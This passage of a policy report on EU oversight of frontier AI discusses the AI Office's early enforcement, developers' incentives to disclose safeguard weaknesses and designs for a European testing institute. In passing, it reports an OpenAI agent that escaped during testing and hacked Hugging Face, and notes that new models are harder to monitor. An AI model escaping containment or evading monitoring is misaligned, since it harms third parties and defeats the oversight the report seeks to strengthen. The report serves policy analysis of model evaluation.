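The Commission has tried to buy some of the missing expertise through a tender of about €9 million for outside help with evaluations, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget for one year. Contractors can build tests for the office, but they don't solve the problem of access to models. The Next Web reported in July that the office's outside evaluators had also struggled to get some frontier models.

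The Scientific Panel is another source of expertise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without a separate call for applications, which makes the panel the quickest way to add testers in an emergency. But experts with other work could not easily replace a full-time team that tests one model after another.

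### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in dealings with the office, writes that its approach had been "very cooperative" until then.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The office was therefore using its legal powers to learn about the kind of voluntary arrangement AISI depends on. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

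Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This gives developers a reason to talk to the office before it compels them to. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company can face a fine if it still does not respond.

The summer's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were a harder case for the office. OpenAI's escaped agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". By "we" he may have meant only Parliament, since Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

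Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews for this account. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

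On 11 September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had already publicly warned the developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had not recalled any. Both companies had replied to its questions, and it was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so it had not begun evaluating either company's models under Article 92.

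Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. Such proceedings can end in a fine but would not by themselves give the office a model to test. The companies may also have a good defence, because the incidents happened during testing and lawyers doubt that the Act covers this, given its exemption for research. The gap that limits access before release could therefore also protect a developer after an accident. However, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

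Four months without an evaluation is not unusual for a new regulator. Christoph compares the office's position with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case within months and imposed no fines in the first year, but platforms began to take the law more seriously. But frontier models change much faster than social networks. Anthropic produced two successors to Mythos 5 in the four months after the office gained its powers. If the office takes months to move from requesting documents to evaluating a model, it may test one that few customers still use.

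### Enforcing the law and asking for candour

A developer that shows AISI an embarrassing internal result risks a critical report, and showing the same result to the AI Office also risks a fine. In an invented example, a developer with annual sales of $10 billion faces a maximum fine of $300 million. It has found a weakness in its safeguards, and expert help repairing it would be worth $10 million. Telling the office carries a 5% chance of the maximum fine, while hiding the weakness after the office has asked about it carries a 20% chance.

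| Developer's choice ($ million) | Value of help | Expected cost of leaks | Expected fine | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell AISI | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Tell the AI Office without being asked | 10 | 1 | 15 | −6 |
| Answer the AI Office's specific question | 10 | 1 | 15 | −6 |
| Hide the weakness from the AI Office after it asks | 0 | 0 | 60 | −60 |

In this example, the developer tells AISI about the weakness voluntarily but tells the office only if asked, because it loses nothing by staying silent until then. The office therefore learns of the weakness only if its staff know enough to ask the right question.

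The Commission can reduce this problem by treating developers that disclose weaknesses leniently. If disclosing the weakness carried only a 1% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine would fall to $3 million and the developer would gain $6 million by telling the office. The Act allows some leniency, since the Commission must take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine. The promise of more trust for signatories of the Code also encourages disclosure. But a developer's lawyers will want to see how the Commission treats the first company that discloses a weakness.

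Some public evidence suggests that developers share more with bodies that cannot punish them. OpenAI shared unreleased safeguards with AISI, while the AI Office was not satisfied with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to it. Anthropic's choice of AISI and ENISA to test Mythos models is also consistent with this.

The AI Office's lack of a testing record explains its weak position in 2026 at least as well as its future powers do. Until August of that year the office, like AISI, could not fine anyone, yet it had less access than AISI. Developers knew that its powers were coming, which may have made them careful, but OpenAI still offered it two models in May.

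The main advantage of legal power is that it stops a developer from withdrawing cooperation whenever it likes, as Google did with AISI over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Martino Lena points out that, within days of releasing Mythos 5.1 without AISI, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators. However, Anthropic could freely reverse that decision. The AI Office does not need a developer's goodwill to see the developer's next released model, so it can also reach conclusions the developer dislikes without risking its access.

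However, the law makes access more dependable mainly after a model's release, and even then an American export order could stop a developer from complying. It also does little to secure the informal help that short evaluations depend on, such as OpenAI's warning to METR about a possible bug. A developer that could be fined has less reason to give such a warning if the bug makes its model look safe.

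A regulator therefore needs at least as much technical skill as a voluntary partner. If the office demands API access to a released model, the developer might provide it with every safeguard switched on. The model would then refuse most of the dangerous tasks, and the office would learn little about what it could do without those safeguards. A more experienced team would ask for a version without refusal training, the filter scores and the model's written reasoning. Developers may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder an evaluation, but the office can object only to restrictions that its testers recognise.

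Checking developers' documents also takes technical skill. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including evaluation results and the computing power used in training. The Commission can already fine a developer for giving false information, but it must first find out that the information is false.

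## Plans for a stronger European testing body

Most of the leading organisations that test frontier models before release are outside the EU. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, called it "a matter of urgency" to have some of that expertise inside the EU. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*, member states and other EU institutions had pressed for such a plan since Anthropic launched Mythos in April, and the temporary American export controls added to the pressure. Hungary, a group of independent experts and the AI Office's own advisers have since proposed other ideas, but few of them would create a testing body.

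### A testing capacity by 2027

The Commission intends to launch a call to set up an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models", with a target date of 2027. The new body must cover cybersecurity and could also cover biotechnology. The word "call" suggests that an outside organisation or consortium would run it with EU money, although the Commission has not settled the body's legal form.

Developers that have signed the Code of Practice often need an independent evaluator, and the new body would offer them a European one. It would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but would not certify that the model complies with the law. Developers could still choose METR or Apollo.

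The plan contains no budget or staff number for this body, though it gives figures for other items, such as €200 million for research on AI-based cyber defence by the end of the current EU budget period. AISI's annual budget, at most £660,000 per member of technical staff, gives a rough idea of the likely cost. At that ratio, a European team of 50 would cost up to £33 million a year, about four times the AI Office's €9 million tender for outside help. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations, which seems fair on testing so far.

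The AI Office has made more progress in deciding who counts as a qualified evaluator. On 15 July it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their skill and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should know the field and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The system may still change. If the office adopts it, the office will score a Commission-funded body alongside that body's private competitors, which could reasonably complain.

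### Testers inside the developers

In October 2026 the Hungarian government published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST), which would involve EU experts much earlier. Bede (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444, reports that these experts could join while a developer was still building and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work.

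Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, promoted the idea in Brussels on 1 December and argued that developers' voluntary promises were not enough. He gave no budget or staff number in the remarks that Bede reports. The proposal is a long way from becoming law, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation. It would probably need a new law, since the AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Without one, a company in San Francisco could refuse to let the team in.

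Developers have already accepted part of what Hungary wants. METR's staff have attacked monitoring systems inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators. But neither company is known to have given outside evaluators the power to stop its work. An engineer who knows that an evaluator could halt a year's training has good reason to tell that evaluator as little as possible, so FAST might gain access but learn less than METR did.

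The AI Office is exploring the use of resident testers who would not have the power to stop development. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", which means giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop will consider who should grade these evaluators and when a developer may redact or delay their reports. It may also discuss rotating individual evaluators to make it harder for them to grow too close to the people they assess.

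Other countries share Hungary's wish for more than voluntary promises. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called in September for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Mandatory testing would increase the demand for skilled testers without increasing their supply.

### Access to models as users

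Several European plans focus on gaining access to frontier models or building them. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) presents findings to which over 100 experts contributed, and which do not represent the Commission's official position. The experts warned that the next one to two years could be decisive. They wanted the EU to use its market, regulations and industrial strengths to secure access to foreign models, and to work with trusted partners in a similar position.

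The experts' advice informs the European Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission is setting up with France and Germany. The Initiative would back ambitious research, attract talent and help researchers start companies. The July action plan gives no budget or staff number for it, and the cost could be very high. *Frontier AI Initiative*, a comment on the project by the think tank CFG, cites an estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. Testing is not the Initiative's purpose, though it could train people who later become testers.

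*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models, because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. Its contributors wrote it between May and September without funding from any company, government or EU institution. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the senior experts, including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was its editorial lead. Its contributors want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026), up from about 5% now, according to CFG's *AI preparedness*. One contributor presented the strategy to the AI Board on 18 November, as Uuk reports, but no government has to act on it.

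Guaranteed use would help a testing body only indirectly, because customers usually get a model on release day with its safeguards on, while testers want it earlier and with the safeguards off. But a European government negotiating a long contract with a developer could also ask for testing access, which the developer might grant more readily as part of a large sale.

### Sharing the work with AISI

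Europe could also rely partly on Britain's testers. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford, sort the work of the AI Office and AISI into four levels of engagement. Applied to evaluations, the levels look like this:

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Both bodies work on a problem as one team | Joint tests of released models |
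| Coordination | Each adapts its work to the other's | Agreeing who evaluates which systems |
| Communication | Each informs the other without expecting a change | Sharing evaluation tools |
| Separation | Each works alone | Tests that need sensitive information or special model access |

Most pre-release tests would fall under separation, so the AI Office would not get AISI's most valuable results through the arrangement. AISI could hardly share them freely anyway, because a developer that showed it a flaw in confidence would be much more careful about what it disclosed next time if AISI passed the flaw to a regulator that could fine the company.

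The brief would create no new body and sets out no budget. It dates from March 2025, when the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations. Thurnherr and colleagues thought joint testing promising once the office had a technical unit, which it now has. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised closer safety cooperation with Britain and Canada, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The Record reports that the July action plan also commits the AI Office to taking part in an evaluation network that AISI coordinates. The two bodies could start by jointly testing released models, which would let AISI's staff see how good their European colleagues are.

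### Whether the British method can be copied

Pay is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the AI Office's staff pay very little tax. The office's top advertised salary was well below AISI's before tax. But British income tax and national insurance would take about £56,000 of the £145,000 that AISI pays staff below its senior leadership, leaving roughly $120,000, the same as the office's top salary. Both pay far less than a frontier developer would. CFG recommends that governments pay AI experts close to industry salaries, which Britain did not do.

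The AI Office's slow hiring and its citizenship rule matter more, because Britain gave AISI greater freedom on both. EU staff rules allow exceptions on citizenship, so the Commission could hire some British or American testers without changing the law. Moving the testers into a new EU agency would not solve the problem, because an agency would normally have the same staff rules as the Commission. An independent non-profit could set its own salaries and hire whomever it liked. Germany offers a possible precedent at national level. Grimm points out that the country passed a special law to give SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, more freedom in hiring and financing.

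Contracting is also slow. Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023 and published its first technical results 13 months later. If the Commission chose an operator for its new capacity in mid-2027 and the operator matched the British pace, the first results would come in the summer of 2028. The AI Office took 98 days to publish a report on its one-day workshop of 15 July, and Anthropic and OpenAI together released at least five models in that time. A new body could save time by arranging standing contracts for computing and specialist testers before it needs them.

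Computing power is probably the easiest condition to meet, since closed models run on their developers' servers. The Commission hopes to open its AI Factories (public computing centres for AI) to teams that test models for cyber defence. An evaluation institute would need a guaranteed share of that capacity, because European companies that train models want the same machines.

Secure facilities will take longer. ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre are building a testing platform, but participants must bring their own access to a model, use their own tools and pay their own costs, so an organisation that lacks access to Mythos can't get it by joining. The Commission also says the platform will not evaluate models for compliance with the AI Act, because that takes different skills and resources. A new institute that wanted to run cyber tests on Anthropic's unreleased models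 would from its first day have to meet the practices the company set in August.

National governments issue most security clearances and hold most classified knowledge of threats. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and Commission staff who need a clearance depend on vetting by their home country. An EU body could borrow cleared experts from national agencies, which would be much quicker than building its own intelligence links, but France or Germany might not want to share secrets with colleagues from other member states. Clearances and classified knowledge may also matter less than people assume, since METR gained deep access without them.

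A testing body also needs protection when its results are unwelcome. The Commission negotiates with Washington on trade and with Anthropic on access, and a critical report could complicate either. It also supports European developers. This year it awarded public computing time to a consortium building an open European model, so testers inside the Commission might have to publish faults in a model their employer had supported. AISI faces a similar conflict, because it belongs to a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. A contract with several years' funding and a guaranteed right to publish would protect a new European body better than promises of independence.

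Keeping the new testing body separate from the enforcers would be harder than it appears in the July plan. The body would be outside the AI Office, but the Code of Practice requires developers to send the office any available reports from outside evaluators, so the regulator could soon learn of a serious weakness the body found. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer gained by telling AISI about a weakness and lost by volunteering it to the AI Office. If the new body's findings went straight to the office, telling the body about a weakness would put the developer in nearly the same position as telling the office.

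The Commission could soften this by giving developers time to repair a flaw before the institute completed its report, and by treating repaired flaws leniently. In the same example, leniency was enough to persuade the developer to share information.

### Four designs compared

The EU could expand the AI Office, set up an institute at arm's length from it, make ENISA the testing body, or connect the national institutes in a network. The ratings below are rough, and those for the new institute assume that its legal form exempts it from EU staff rules.

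| Condition | Bigger AI Office | Institute at arm's length | ENISA | National network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and hiring | Fails under present rules | Meets | Fails under present rules | Varies by country |
| Speed of contracting | Partly: can appoint Scientific Panel members quickly | Meets once running, but slow to set up | Partly: normal EU procurement | Varies by country |
| Computing | Meets | Partly: needs a guaranteed share | Partly: platform still under construction | Partly: larger countries only |
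| Secure facilities and clearances | Partly | Fails at first | Partly: already tests Mythos 5 | Meets in larger countries |
| Classified threat knowledge | Fails | Partly: through borrowed staff | Partly: cyber only | Meets in larger countries |
| Political protection | Fails | Meets, with secure funding and publication rights | Partly | Depends on each government |
| Separation from enforcers | Fails | Partly: reports reach the AI Office | Meets | Mostly meets |

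There is a good case for a bigger AI Office, although it does badly in the table. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the office must be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself rather than depend on developers' statements. An outside institute that relies on developers' goodwill may be reluctant to contradict them. But the office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer, so new staff could easily end up on other work. Expanding it would do more to improve enforcement than to improve access to models before release.

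ENISA's advantage is that developers already share models with it, but it got access after their release and works only on cybersecurity. To replace AISI, it would have to learn to test for biological misuse, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and EU governments would have to give it a wider mandate. It would do better as a specialist partner that tests how well models find and repair flaws in European software.

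National institutes are strongest on clearances and threat knowledge, but developers would have to deal with several of them. In the earlier example of overlapping tests, the developer accepted only six teams, and AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo fill four of those places. If five European institutes applied separately, the developer would turn away three, however good they were. A network would need one team to deal with developers on behalf of all its members, which would make it much like a single institute.

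The arm's-length institute seems the best of the four, mainly because it could hire freely and publish without a commissioner's approval. Its security would be weak at first, but national agencies could lend it cleared staff and secure rooms. The Commission's planned capacity could become such an institute if the call for it includes long-term funding and a right to publish. If the call funds only a two-year project, good testers will probably stay in their current jobs.

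### Doubts and replies

A new body may not add many testers to those Europe already has, because it could recruit them from the AI Office. The Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If an institute with faster hiring and better pay took 20 of those 40, Europe would gain hardly any skill, and the office that enforces the law would be weaker.

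The supply of qualified staff can grow, though. The AI Office's expert advisers say that the EU trains a significant share of the world's AI talent, and that much of it could be persuaded to work for a respected institute closer to home. The European Commission already funds research on better ways to evaluate general-purpose models, which should produce some people with the right training. Britain's team grew from a single researcher, and METR's is still small. A European institute could also start with AISI's free software and published playbook. It would still need experienced leaders, and would probably have to recruit several from Britain or the United States.

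AISI's lead is a harder problem, because developers know its staff and its testers have years of practice at finding flaws in developers' safeguards. A European institute that repeated the same tests would offer them little. But the Code of Practice creates demand for outside evaluators that did not exist when AISI began, and an institute with a high score from the AI Office could save developers time in showing that they comply with the Code. The institute could also test things that AISI has less reason to study, such as whether safeguards work as well in Polish or Greek as in English, or how a model behaves in a simulation of a European power grid. This work would give it a record of its own, and developers would not have to choose between it and AISI.

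A good testing record would not prevent the American government from cutting off a European institute, as it did AISI in September. CEPS objected in June that Europe was waiting its turn for access to Mythos, and that Washington could end even that prospect overnight. The European Commission wants its planned blueprint for access to include emergency measures for when a developer or foreign government withdraws a model, but it can't make an American company break an American export order. An institute could keep working on open models during an interruption, as AISI could.

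Washington's position may also change. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for global AI rules after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time. Until then, the White House can make requests like the one in September.

European law could help a developer resist a request, though not an order. In the invented example of a British testing law, $100 million in British profits was enough to outweigh American displeasure costing the developer up to $108 million. If profits scaled with population, the developer would earn about $643 million in the EU, and the limit would rise to about $651 million. The EU's threat would therefore be harder to ignore than Britain's, although the developer would have to believe that the EU was willing to give up the model, and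 American retaliation could still exceed the limit.

Legal power is also the best reason for Europe to do its own testing rather than leave it to AISI. A developer that cooperated with a skilled European institute would get useful findings and some leniency over the flaws it fixed. If it refused, or supplied a version too restricted to test properly, the AI Office could demand access to the model once it was on the EU market and appoint experts to examine it. Britain had no such power when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without involving AISI.

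For this to work, the institute's testers should normally stay out of enforcement cases, even though the Commission can appoint independent experts and might want the people who know the model best. A developer that had spoken frankly to a tester and later faced the same person as an inspector would not speak frankly again. The July plan is unclear on this separation, because it expects the new capacity both to help developers comply and to support the AI Office's regulatory work.

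The combination would also be weaker before a model's release, when the institute would need developers' consent, much as AISI does. But a developer would know that the office could ask for the same model soon after launch, and might prefer to hear about its flaws from the institute first.
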